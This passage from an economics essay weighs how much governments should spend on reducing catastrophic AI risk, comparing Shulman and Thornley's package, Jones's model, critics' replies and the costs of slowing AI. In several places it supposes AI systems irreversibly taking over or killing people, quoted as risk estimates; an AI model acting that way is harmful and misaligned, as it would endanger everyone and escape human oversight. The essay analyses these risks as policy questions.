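The last step discounts the benefit at 7% a year for ten years, which leaves it well above the $400 billion cost. The package costs $2.2 million per life saved if the lives are not discounted, or $4.3 million if they are (own calculations).

Most of these inputs are deliberately cautious. The $7 million is the bottom of the transport department's range for 2021, and the calculation assumes the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end. With the department's main value of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a risk cut of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate, the benefit is over 20 times the cost. They also calculate that about 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive.

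The margin is much thinner if the analyst values life-years. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, the cautious version is worth $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At $50,000, a threshold that American health researchers often cite, it would be worth about $206 billion (own calculation) and would fail the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure is outdated and has no particular justification. They also believe many of the individual measures would pass even at that threshold.

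The result depends most on the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds consistent with everything we know about ours. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This explains what the number means but gives no evidence that it is right. A cut of 0.1 points would remove about a twentieth of the total risk they start from, and a cut of 0.5 points would remove over a quarter (own calculation). The first seems modest for $400 billion, but the second is much harder to accept without evidence.

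A package can also be worth funding as a whole even if some of its measures aren't. In the cautious version, the benefit is 1.6 times the cost, so any measure less than about 60% as cost-effective as the average isn't worth funding. If the whole package removes 0.5 points, a measure can be an eighth as cost-effective as the average and still be worth funding (own calculations).

Smaller and poorer countries gain less from the same package. Britain has about 69 million people and values a life at roughly $3 million, so cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about $58 billion to Britain at the same discount rate (own calculation). Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the cost. On their cautious figures, a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but it could be worth the cost for a group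 of countries.

### How much of the package is for AI?

The itemised costs add up to $319.6 billion, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion. Pandemic measures make up about $300 billion of the itemised total. Nuclear measures cost up to $10 billion, and AI safety and governance "might cost up to $10 billion as well".

The study doesn't say how much of the 0.1 points comes from the AI work, so it gives no cost per life for AI. We can still calculate what the AI work has to achieve on the same assumptions:

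> 0.1 pp × $10 billion ÷ $646 billion ≈ 0.0015 pp, or about 1 in 65,000

Ord's 10% per century is a little over 1% per decade, so the AI work would have to remove about 1/680 of the AI risk. The other $310 billion would have to remove about 6% of the combined risk from pandemics and nuclear war, if we count only catastrophes that kill 5 billion people (own calculations). The AI work is therefore the easiest part of the package to justify, if Ord is right about the size of the risk.

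But $10 billion over ten years is only $1 billion a year, which is about what the world already spends on AI safety outside AI companies. The study makes a good case for a US government programme of that size, but we can't tell from it whether $100 billion would be well spent.

### How Jones's model works

Jones starts with the value American agencies place on a statistical life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $86,000). If the danger lies within the next 20 years, people could pay about $5,000 a year each, or 5% to 6% of GDP.

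That is what it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. As with Jones's comparison with COVID-19, the right budget also depends on how much of the risk the money removes, which his model is meant to account for.

In the model, an average American divides their income between consumption and safety for about ten years. At the end of that period, AI may kill everyone. Some of the risk is there however much people spend. The rest shrinks as spending rises:

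> Remaining risk = permanent part + removable part × (1 − f)ⁿ

Here f is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, and n is total spending in years of GDP. In the base case, the starting risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and f is one half. Spending one year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%. The person increases safety spending until another dollar is worth more as consumption.

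| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None (base case) | 15.8% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

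*United States. Results from Jones's March 2025 paper.*

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. The starting risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, f from 0% to 99%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he let the starting risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

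Jones repeats the simulation results in slides from August 2025, and the claim about 1% of GDP in the abstract of his published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). In a Stanford University article, Gilson (2026) puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year and quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

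### When does the model say to spend nothing?

The model recommends no spending if even the first dollar buys too little safety. Jones gives an approximate test:

> Spend nothing if f × years until the danger × value of the removable risk < 1

The value of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP per person, is 0.6 in the base case. The test therefore gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which is above 1, so some spending is worthwhile. If spending is only a fifth as effective, or if the starting risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the result falls below 1 and the best budget is zero.

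Recommended spending changes abruptly around that point. Only about 2% of the simulated budgets are above zero but below 1% of GDP (own calculation), so a modest change in the inputs can raise the recommendation from zero to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

The starting risk, the removable share and the effectiveness of spending matter about equally in this test because they are multiplied together. Effectiveness is the most worrying because there is so little evidence about it. Surveys at least provide researchers' estimates of the starting risk, but Jones has no data on effectiveness (f). He draws it evenly from 0% to 99%, which implies only about a 1% chance that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate less than 1% of the removable risk (own calculation). Someone who thinks that money may achieve almost nothing would choose a very different range and get a much lower average.

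### Does the recommended spending pass Jones's own test?

In the model's base case, Americans spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years, or about $136,000 per person in total. This lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. People in the model therefore spend more to remove a third of the risk than the $100,000 that Jones says removing all of it is worth. They spend about $41 million per life saved (own calculations).

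The cause seems to be a unit error. The model uses single years of consumption to value a life, but ten-year blocks for income and safety spending. As a result, it counts the safety that ten years of spending would buy but compares the lives saved with only one year of lost consumption.

When the danger is ten years away, correcting this has the same effect in the model as making the starting risk ten times smaller. Jones says the best budget would be zero at a starting risk of 0.1%. After the correction, it is also zero at his base case of 1%, and the starting risk has to be about 2.5% before any spending is worthwhile. At 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the best budget in the corrected model is 8.3% of GDP a year, which is what Jones gets for a risk of 0.5% without the correction. In his simulations, the share of runs with any spending would fall from two thirds to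 less than a fifth (own calculations, the last one rough).

This undermines the figures of 1% and 8% of GDP, at least for someone who puts the risk at 1%, but it doesn't show that the best budget is zero. Under Jones's curve, even the first dollar spent on safety saves lives at about $25 million each (own calculation). He chose the curve by asking what a whole year's GDP would achieve. That is a poor guide to what the first few billion dollars would achieve, since they would presumably go to the most promising work.

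In the August slides, Jones says it is "straightforward" to justify spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP. At $10 million per life, the spending is justified if it lowers the risk by at least 1 in 34,000, or 1/340 of a 1% risk. That may well be achievable, but in the model's base case $100 billion lowers the risk by only about 1 in 84,000 (own calculations), which is too little to justify the spending.

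### How do the two studies differ?

| | Shulman and Thornley | Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI, pandemic or nuclear war kills at least 5 billion people | AI kills everyone |
| Starting risk | 1.85% in a decade | 1%, in about ten years |
| Value of a life | $7 million, or $11.8 million | $10 million |
| Effect of spending | $400 billion removes 0.1 pp | A year's GDP removes 0.25 pp |
| Recommended spending | Under $400 billion over ten years, at most $10 billion of it on AI | 15.8% of GDP a year |
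| Cost per life saved | $2.2 million | $41 million |

*United States, base cases. The costs per life are own calculations without discounting. Shulman and Thornley use 2021 dollars, and Jones's figures are in roughly 2024 dollars.*

Both studies rely on their authors' judgement of how effective spending would be, and those judgements differ widely. Even at the first dollar of spending, saving a life in Jones's model costs about 11 times as much as it does on average in Shulman and Thornley's package (own calculation). Jones still recommends much more spending, mainly because of the problem with units.

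Shulman and Thornley value each life at the same amount however much is spent. This matters little at $400 billion, or about $1,200 per American, but it could justify a budget larger than the whole economy if the risk were high enough. Jones's model avoids this by making each dollar of consumption more valuable as people have less to consume. After people give up 15.8% of their income, the next dollar is worth about 40% more to them than the first was (own calculation).

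Neither study's conclusion depends on counting future generations, though Jones adds them as an option outside his base case. Shulman and Thornley leave them out on principle, because a government that gave them full weight would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny cuts in risk, and voters wouldn't accept that. They argue that policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk almost as much. They also object to comparing the usual government thresholds with estimates of cost per life-year that count future generations, such as Matheny's for asteroid defence.

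Before either study, the American judge Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to several possible disasters in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. Jones credits Posner and Matheny with using the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a lot to avoid existential risks. Shulman and Thornley call the book a precedent for their method, and also cite it on how much people today could have to sacrifice out of strong concern for future generations. Neither study takes its figures from Posner.

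### Would people really pay this much to avoid extinction?

The economist Judith Chevalier agrees with Jones that society should invest much more in reducing AI risk. But in *Existential AI risk* (2025), she doubts that the usual value of a life predicts what people will pay to prevent extinction. She tests this using American spending on asteroid defence.

She puts the yearly chance of an asteroid destroying the United States, or a large part of it, at 2.4 in a million. She guesses that about $3 billion of spending has halved this, and counts the benefit for ten years:

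> $3 billion ÷ (1.2 in a million × 10 years × 340 million people) ≈ $0.75 million per life

That is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now. Putting $0.75 million into Jones's model would make the best budget in the base case zero, even without correcting the units (own calculation). Chevalier doesn't recommend this. Her figure describes what the government has paid, and she suggests the public may find it hard to judge very small probabilities. In a 2023 survey she cites, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority.

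Her price is also very rough. It assumes that any asteroid big enough to destroy a city would kill all 340 million Americans, wherever in the country it hit. Excluding the smaller asteroids would raise the price to about $1.2 million. If the spending removed a tenth of the original risk instead of half, the price would be $3.7 million. But she describes the halving as permanent, and counting more than ten years of benefits would lower the price (own calculations).

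Chevalier's other objection is that a country can't keep the benefits of AI safety for itself. A government that buys vaccines can give them to its own citizens first, but preventing extinction protects everyone, so other countries may leave the United States to pay. This problem doesn't arise in Jones's model because one person represents all of society. Shulman and Thornley's calculation is a partial answer, since they count only American lives and still find the package worthwhile for the United States. It doesn't address Chevalier's further worry that if rich countries restrain their AI development, others may deliberately take more risk.

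### Is the model asking the right question?

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls Jones's paper "admirably bold" but questions most of its parts. In the slides for his talk, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”* (2023; the year must be a mistake, since Jones's paper is from 2025), he points out that most proposals for reducing AI risk also affect how AI is developed. Jones, however, treats safety as a separate purchase that leaves the benefits of AI unchanged. This is reasonable for some research, but not for a rule that delays a new system.

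For comparison with Jones's minimum, Lashkari reports that total AI investment was about 1% of American GDP at the time, and that spending to limit climate change was between 0.6% and 1.2%. Jones's minimum would therefore have required the country to spend at least as much on making AI safe as it was investing in AI altogether.

Lashkari also suggests allowing for people's dislike of unknown probabilities. A planner could consider every plausible value and choose the budget that does best in the worst case. This approach favors spending more if the planner is unsure only about the size of the risk. But if it is also plausible that spending does nothing, the worst case is one in which the money is wasted, and the best budget for that case is zero (own inference).

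In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the paper, disputes the danger itself. He takes the argument to be that a superintelligent AI would kill people because it felt threatened by them. He replies that people value AI too much to threaten it, as their refusal to slow its development shows. This addresses only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. Jones also worries about people using AI to design a deadly virus, and Gans agrees that malicious use deserves more attention. Gans also objects that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow progress dramatically. If he is right, the main cost would be the lost benefits of AI, which neither study includes.

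### A much higher estimate

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, has the highest figure. They find that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid the risk from AI, even using Yann LeCun's very low estimate of that risk.

An ordinary value of a life gives a much smaller figure. At $10 million per life, removing a 0.01% risk, LeCun's upper limit, is worth a one-time payment of $1,000 per person, while ten percent of American consumption is about $5,600 per person every year (own calculations). Much of the difference is presumably because the planner stands to lose an endless future of AI-driven abundance as well as the lives of people today.

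Growiec and Prettner compare a risky future with one in which abundance is certain, so their figure of 10% of consumption is the value of eliminating the risk entirely. No available programme would do that, and one that removed only a hundredth of the risk would be worth far less.

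## What if reducing the risk means slowing AI down?

A research grant costs its budget, but a delay also means going without what AI would have provided in the meantime, such as higher incomes, new medicines and safer cars. Suppose a year's delay postpones medical advances that would have cut deaths worldwide by 10%. About 6 million more people would die, so the delay would have to lower the risk of human extinction by about 0.08 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses (own calculation). That reduction in risk is more than 3,000 times the one that would justify a $1 billion grant at the US transport department's value of a life.

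### The cost in money

If AI eventually raises output to a higher level, delaying AI by a year means the economy reaches every point on the way up a year late. Over time, the lost output adds up to one year of the full gain.

Even sceptics of AI expect gains large enough to make slowing it down expensive. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) argues that if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, total output in the United States and Britain would rise by only 20%. One year of that gain is about $6.2 trillion in the United States. At $14.2 million per life, a year's delay would have to lower every American's risk of death by 0.13 percentage points to be worth that much. If AI raised output by only 1%, a year's delay would cost $310 billion and would have to lower the risk by 0.006 percentage points (own calculations, without discounting).

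These sums are based on a delay that postpones all of AI's benefits, but most proposals would leave existing systems in use. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argues that today's models alone could transform medicine and the economy. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes a "hardwired pause" that would stop the production of chips capable of training new frontier models but allow chips that run approved ones. Under such rules, a delay would postpone only the benefits that require more powerful models.

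The cost to a company can also differ from the cost to society. If a developer holds back a model and its customers buy a similar one from a rival, the developer loses sales but the customers lose little.

### The cost in lives

About 62 million people die each year, out of a world population of 8.2 billion. The calculation for a 10% cut in deaths is:

> 62 million × 10% = 6.2 million lives
>
> 6.2 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.08 pp

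| Cut in yearly deaths that AI would bring | Lives lost in a year's delay | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 62,000 | 0.0008 pp |
| 1% | 620,000 | 0.008 pp |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 0.08 pp |
| 50% | 31 million | 0.38 pp |

*World. Own calculation, without discounting.*

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). If he is right, the bottom row may be closest. But if clinical trials slow medicine more than a shortage of ideas does, delaying AI by a year may delay new drugs by much less than a year.

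The delay is easier to justify when counting life-years instead of lives. If the medicines would give each person they save 12 more years, while people alive today have 40 years left on average, the break-even cut in risk for the 10% case falls from 0.08 to about 0.02 percentage points (own illustration).

A delay that doesn't lower the risk at all prevents no deaths, so it fails this test whatever it costs. It might still gain life-years by postponing the catastrophe. If the risk of extinction is 10%, a one-year delay would give everyone a 10% chance of living an extra year, or 820 million expected life-years. Getting new medicines a year later would lose about 74 million life-years (own illustration). This argument for delay fails if AI would greatly extend people's lives, because each year of waiting would then lose far more life-years.

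### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Before his model of safety spending, Jones wrote a paper about how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In the simpler of its two models, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% for each year people use it, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as:

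> Value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption < yearly growth ÷ yearly risk

The right-hand side is 10. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or roughly six times yearly consumption. Six is less than 10, so people should start using AI. As they get richer, another year of life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption, and they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

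The timing of that point depends on their risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing (logarithmic utility), people should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a 33% chance of extinction. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. With a coefficient of 3, the acceptable risk is 2%.

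If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side falls to 5 and people should never use AI, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says both risk values are "completely made up", so the 33% figure is not a recommendation.

In his other model, people choose once between adopting AI permanently, with a one-time risk that it kills everyone at once, and continuing with 2% growth forever. The table shows the highest risk they should accept.

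| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite income | AI brings 10% growth and halves death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

*Jones's results.*

At the two higher levels of risk aversion, even infinite income justifies only a small risk, because consumption can improve a life only so much. In the model, the benefit of living longer has no such limit. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, explains that only the total risk of death matters, whether it comes from cancer or from AI.

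The figures of 25% to 30% come from how the model discounts the future, by 1% a year for impatience and another 1% for the chance of dying. Halving the death rate lowers the total from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future a third more valuable. A 75% chance of that future is worth as much as the original one, so people would accept a 25% risk for longevity alone (own calculation).

These limits apply to a choice between AI now and no AI ever. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk can't be lowered any further. Even someone who would accept a 25% risk should prefer a 5% risk a few years later, if they wouldn't lose too much by waiting. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and so would accept less risk.

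### When is it worth waiting?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). While humanity waits, 170,000 people die every day. He counts only the interests of people alive today, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average but would have 1,400 if superintelligence stopped ageing. On these assumptions, launching it immediately raises their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

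That threshold depends on giving a year of life many centuries from now as much weight as one next year. At a 3% discount rate, it falls to about 44%. Without discounting, it is 33% if AI adds only 20 years to people's lives (own calculations). In Bostrom's more complicated models, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk, and the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is short if safety improves very quickly, because the risk soon becomes low, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Discounting at 3% makes the best delay longer.

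Bostrom's model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate that leaves people 40 years on average, which is 2.5% a year, over three times the actual worldwide rate of 0.76%. If superintelligence would end nearly all deaths, a one-year delay would need to lower the risk by about 0.76 percentage points to be worthwhile at the actual death rate, compared with up to 2.5 points at the model's rate (own calculations).

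Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds a six-month pause to Jones's framework. In the model, AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and the pause lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. Depending on the assumptions, the pause raises the value of the future by up to 3.27% or lowers it by about 0.4%. Surprisingly, the pause helps only when people are less risk-averse, probably because they would then use AI for much longer, so a lower yearly risk protects them for more years. Houlden warns against taking the numbers too literally.

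Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom also sets aside the interests of future generations. Counting them would strongly favour waiting if the delay lowers the risk of extinction, since they would lose little from a few years' delay.

But a delay can also leave humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that delaying superintelligence tends to raise the total risk if AI is less dangerous than all the other threats it could remove. Toby Ord estimates a 3% risk per century from engineered pandemics. If AI would eliminate that risk, each year of delay adds about 0.03 percentage points (own calculation), less than half of the 0.08 points in the main example.

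### What do AI laws cost?

A law that requires paperwork and testing is much cheaper than one that holds back a technology. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total is about 5% to 9% of the system's value (own calculation). The proposal's "high-risk" category covers uses such as screening job applicants, so the estimate is a poor guide to the cost of rules for the most advanced models.

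California's and New York's frontier AI laws mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, so most of the direct cost is staff time. For comparison, Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others. If a law like California's made each of five developers employ 150 extra people at $1 million each, it would cost $750 million a year. It would break even if it lowered the risk of a catastrophe that killed every American by 1 in 6.4 million (own illustration). Both laws probably cost much less than $750 million a year.

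If the same law also delayed AI progress by one month, about 520,000 more people would die in the example where AI cuts deaths by 10%, and the law would have to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 16,000 to make up for those deaths (own calculation). For strict rules, the length of the delay therefore matters much more than the compliance budget.

### How costly are the 2026 proposals?

In September 2026, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work can keep up. In November, he proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait and has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

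These periods don't translate directly into delays. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate how much later powerful AI would arrive. The table applies the 10% cut in deaths to his estimates and to two longer delays.

| Measure | Delay to powerful AI | Lives lost | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
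| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days | 34,000–51,000 | 0.0004–0.0006 pp |
| 14-day wait | about 4 weeks | 480,000 | 0.006 pp |
| 60–90-day wait | 3.5–5 months | 1.8–2.6 million | 0.02–0.03 pp |
| Slowdown of one or two years | 1–2 years | 6–12 million | 0.08–0.15 pp |
| Ten-year pause | 10 years | 62 million | 0.76 pp |

*World. The last two columns are own calculations and assume that the medical benefits arrive later by the same amount. For the waiting periods, the delay is to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, if the rule applies throughout the period of rapid progress.*

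Supporters expect benefits well above these thresholds. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk, because researchers can learn a lot from today's models. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gave an example in which AI has a 75% chance of irreversibly taking over if development goes at full speed, but only about 40% if developers must keep their assessed risk below a limit. Even if only one takeover in ten killed everyone, the limit would cut the risk of extinction by 3.5 percentage points, more than four times the threshold for a ten-year pause (own calculation). But the group chose those numbers for illustration and says it is highly uncertain how hard AI will be to control.

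The lower the risk is to begin with, the larger the share of it a slowdown has to remove to break even. A year's slowdown has to remove about 1/130 of a 10% risk of extinction, but about a fifth of the superforecasters' 0.4%. If the risk is below 0.01%, as Yann LeCun thinks, even removing all of it wouldn't be enough, unless AI would save far fewer lives than the example assumes (own calculations).

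Advocates of slowing down also disagree about how much time would be enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years and probably an international agreement, so he would rather pause AI research as soon as possible. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

An American slowdown might not delay dangerous AI by much if Chinese companies kept going at full speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this fear is exaggerated. It puts Chinese developers six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and research. An American slowdown would therefore slow them too. If it didn't, the slowdown would prevent few deaths, but it would also cause fewer than the table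 suggests, because Chinese AI could still help develop new medicines.

A permanent ban is harder to justify by this standard than any delay, because the deaths it fails to prevent add up every year. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed outlawing superintelligent AI for good, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If a ban meant forgoing a 10% cut in deaths for 50 years, it would fail to prevent 310 million deaths, and it would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 3.8 percentage points to offset them (own calculation). Someone who puts the risk at 10% could still support the ban, but not someone who puts it at 2%, unless existing or less powerful AI could provide most of the medical benefits.

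## Can a yardstick made for small, measured risks be applied to AI?

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is based on small, measurable risks, whereas an AI catastrophe might threaten everyone at once and has never happened. Differences like these lead to five objections to using the VSL for AI. The objections seriously weaken comparisons with wasteful programmes and the case for AI budgets of several percent of GDP. They are less damaging to the case for spending a few billion dollars, although nobody can yet check how much risk that money would remove.

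### Can people pay what the formula implies?

Nobody can pay more than they own, so multiplying the VSL by a large enough risk gives an impossible answer. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, put the average American's lifetime consumption at about $1.6 million and a typical VSL at seven times that, or $11.2 million (2017 dollars). They also give a formula for how much a person would really sacrifice. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, it simplifies to:

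> Share of lifetime consumption given up = 7 × risk ÷ (1 + 7 × risk)

The table shows what a couple would pay to remove a risk of death that they both face, assuming they will spend $3.2 million between them over the rest of their lives.

| Risk to each partner | VSL × risk | What they would pay (risk aversion 2) | What they would pay (risk aversion 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $22,400 | $22,200 | $22,100 |
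| 1% | $224,000 | $209,000 | $197,000 |
| 5% | $1.1 million | $830,000 | $680,000 |
| 10% | $2.2 million | $1.3 million | $1.0 million |
| 20% | $4.5 million | $1.9 million | $1.4 million |

*United States, 2017 dollars. Own calculation from Martin and Pindyck's formula.*

The usual method overstates what the couple would pay by 7% to 14% for a 1% risk, and by 35% to 64% for a 5% risk. For risks above about 14%, it gives a sum larger than everything they will ever spend. The error becomes serious at much smaller risks if they have to pay quickly. At $11.2 million per life, removing a 0.37% risk would take everything they spend in a year (own calculations).

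The same thing happens when the VSL is applied to a whole country. Martin and Pindyck calculate that, at the VSL, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the next 40 years of American GDP.

But the size of the error depends on how much risk the money removes, which can be tiny even when the total risk is large. The error is negligible for the 1-in-4.8-million cut that would justify a $1 billion programme, and only about 0.4% for the cut of 0.055 percentage points in Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package (own calculation). Any large risk that the programme leaves in place slightly raises what people would pay, because money is no use to someone who dies anyway. A remaining risk of 10% raises it by about 11% (own calculation, assuming people don't care what happens to their money after death).

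So the objection hardly affects research grants, but it does rule out pricing an entire 10% risk at 10% of the VSL and treating the result as a budget. *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life* argues more broadly that a single VSL can mislead, especially if the amount people will pay per unit of risk depends on the size of the change in risk.

### What if several catastrophes compete for the same money?

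*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2014) shows that a government facing several possible catastrophes should not always prevent them all, even if preventing any one of them would be worth more than it costs.

"Averting Catastrophes: The Strange Economics of Scylla and Charybdis" measures the benefit of preventing a catastrophe as the largest share of consumption that people would give up forever to remove the threat, and the cost as a permanent tax on consumption. One example has a severe threat and two milder ones. Removing the severe threat is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%. Removing either of the milder ones is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. Considered alone, each of the three projects has a benefit greater than its cost.

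| Threats removed | Consumption left after the tax | Net gain, as a rise in consumption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| The severe one | 67% | 33% |
| The two milder ones | 64% | 41% |
| All three | 43% | 37% |

*Own calculation from Martin and Pindyck's example, with risk aversion of 2.*

The best choice is to remove the two milder threats and live with the severe one. Once the milder ones are gone, removing the severe one is worth 31% of people's remaining consumption but still costs 33% (own calculation). Martin and Pindyck summarize the reason as "benefits add, costs multiply". Each extra project adds the same benefit in wellbeing, but its tax falls on people whom earlier taxes have already made poorer.

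The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) explains the result through people's appetite for risk. If a government eliminated the threat of catastrophic climate change, people would feel safer and be less willing to pay for protection from asteroids.

Martin and Pindyck also apply the method to seven real threats, not including AI, using rough figures. With risk aversion of 2, they would prevent a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With risk aversion of 4, they would add the climate catastrophe and drop bioterrorism and storms.

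The ordinary test still works for projects that are small compared with the economy, if there aren't too many of them. Each of the seven threats in the list would cost 1% to 4% of consumption to prevent, whereas $1 billion is about 0.003% of American GDP. But even a small project is worth less if the government has already paid for several large ones. If the government prevented the threats that Martin and Pindyck recommend preventing, an extra small project would need benefits of about 1.5 times its cost with risk aversion of 2, or 4.8 times with risk aversion of 4. The cut in AI risk needed to justify spending $1 billion would then rise from 1 in 4.8 million to between 1 in 3.3 million and 1 in 1 million (own calculations).

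These examples involve only lost consumption. In their 2019 paper, Martin and Pindyck add deaths by working out what loss of consumption would be equally bad. With risk aversion of 2, an event that kills 5% of people is as bad as one that cuts everyone's consumption by 26%. They estimate that Americans would give up around 10% of consumption forever to be rid of pandemics like the 1918 flu, if one occurs every 50 years on average. About 40% of that willingness to pay exists only because people also face the threat of economic collapse. Each threat therefore makes the others more worth preventing for as long as it remains. An earlier draft, *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (Pindyck and Martin, 2017), warns that preventing a major pandemic might crowd out a policy to prevent extreme climate change.

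The model fits human extinction less well, because it assumes that some people survive and inherit what the dead leave behind. Extinction is also a reason to prevent several threats together, because saving people from a pandemic achieves less if AI kills them five years later. A lower risk from AI therefore makes pandemic vaccines somewhat more valuable.

Money spent on averting one catastrophe can't be spent on averting another. This is a strong objection to a study such as Jones's, which recommends spending 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk in its base case without considering any other threat. It is a much weaker objection to a programme costing a few billion dollars.

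### Can any invented probability justify the spending?

A stranger could offer to sell the government a $1 billion device that he says has a 1-in-100-million chance of saving the world. At $14.2 million per life, everyone alive is worth about $116,000 trillion in total, so the device is worth $1.16 billion and passes a cost-benefit test. If an analyst also counts 10,000 trillion future life-years at $100,000 each, a one-in-a-trillion chance is enough (own illustrations). Nobody can show that the stranger's probability is too high, or refute a second stranger who says the device has the same chance of destroying the world.

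Supporters of AI spending can reply that governments often act on judgement, as McNamara did when he recommended a new missile partly as insurance against an unlikely Soviet threat. Engineers also estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened at a particular dam or reactor. Martin and Pindyck had plenty of data on floods, storms and earthquakes, but for nuclear terrorism they relied on the subjective estimates of a few authors.

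The reply is right that an unmeasured probability can be useful. But some judgements deserve much more trust than others, and four questions help to tell them apart.

**Does evidence change the estimate?** Better data and simulations have both lowered and raised the estimate of asteroid deaths, and a more detailed analysis changed how staff at the US nuclear regulator viewed filters. The AI Impacts median rose from 5% to 10%, but this may largely reflect people's preference for round numbers.

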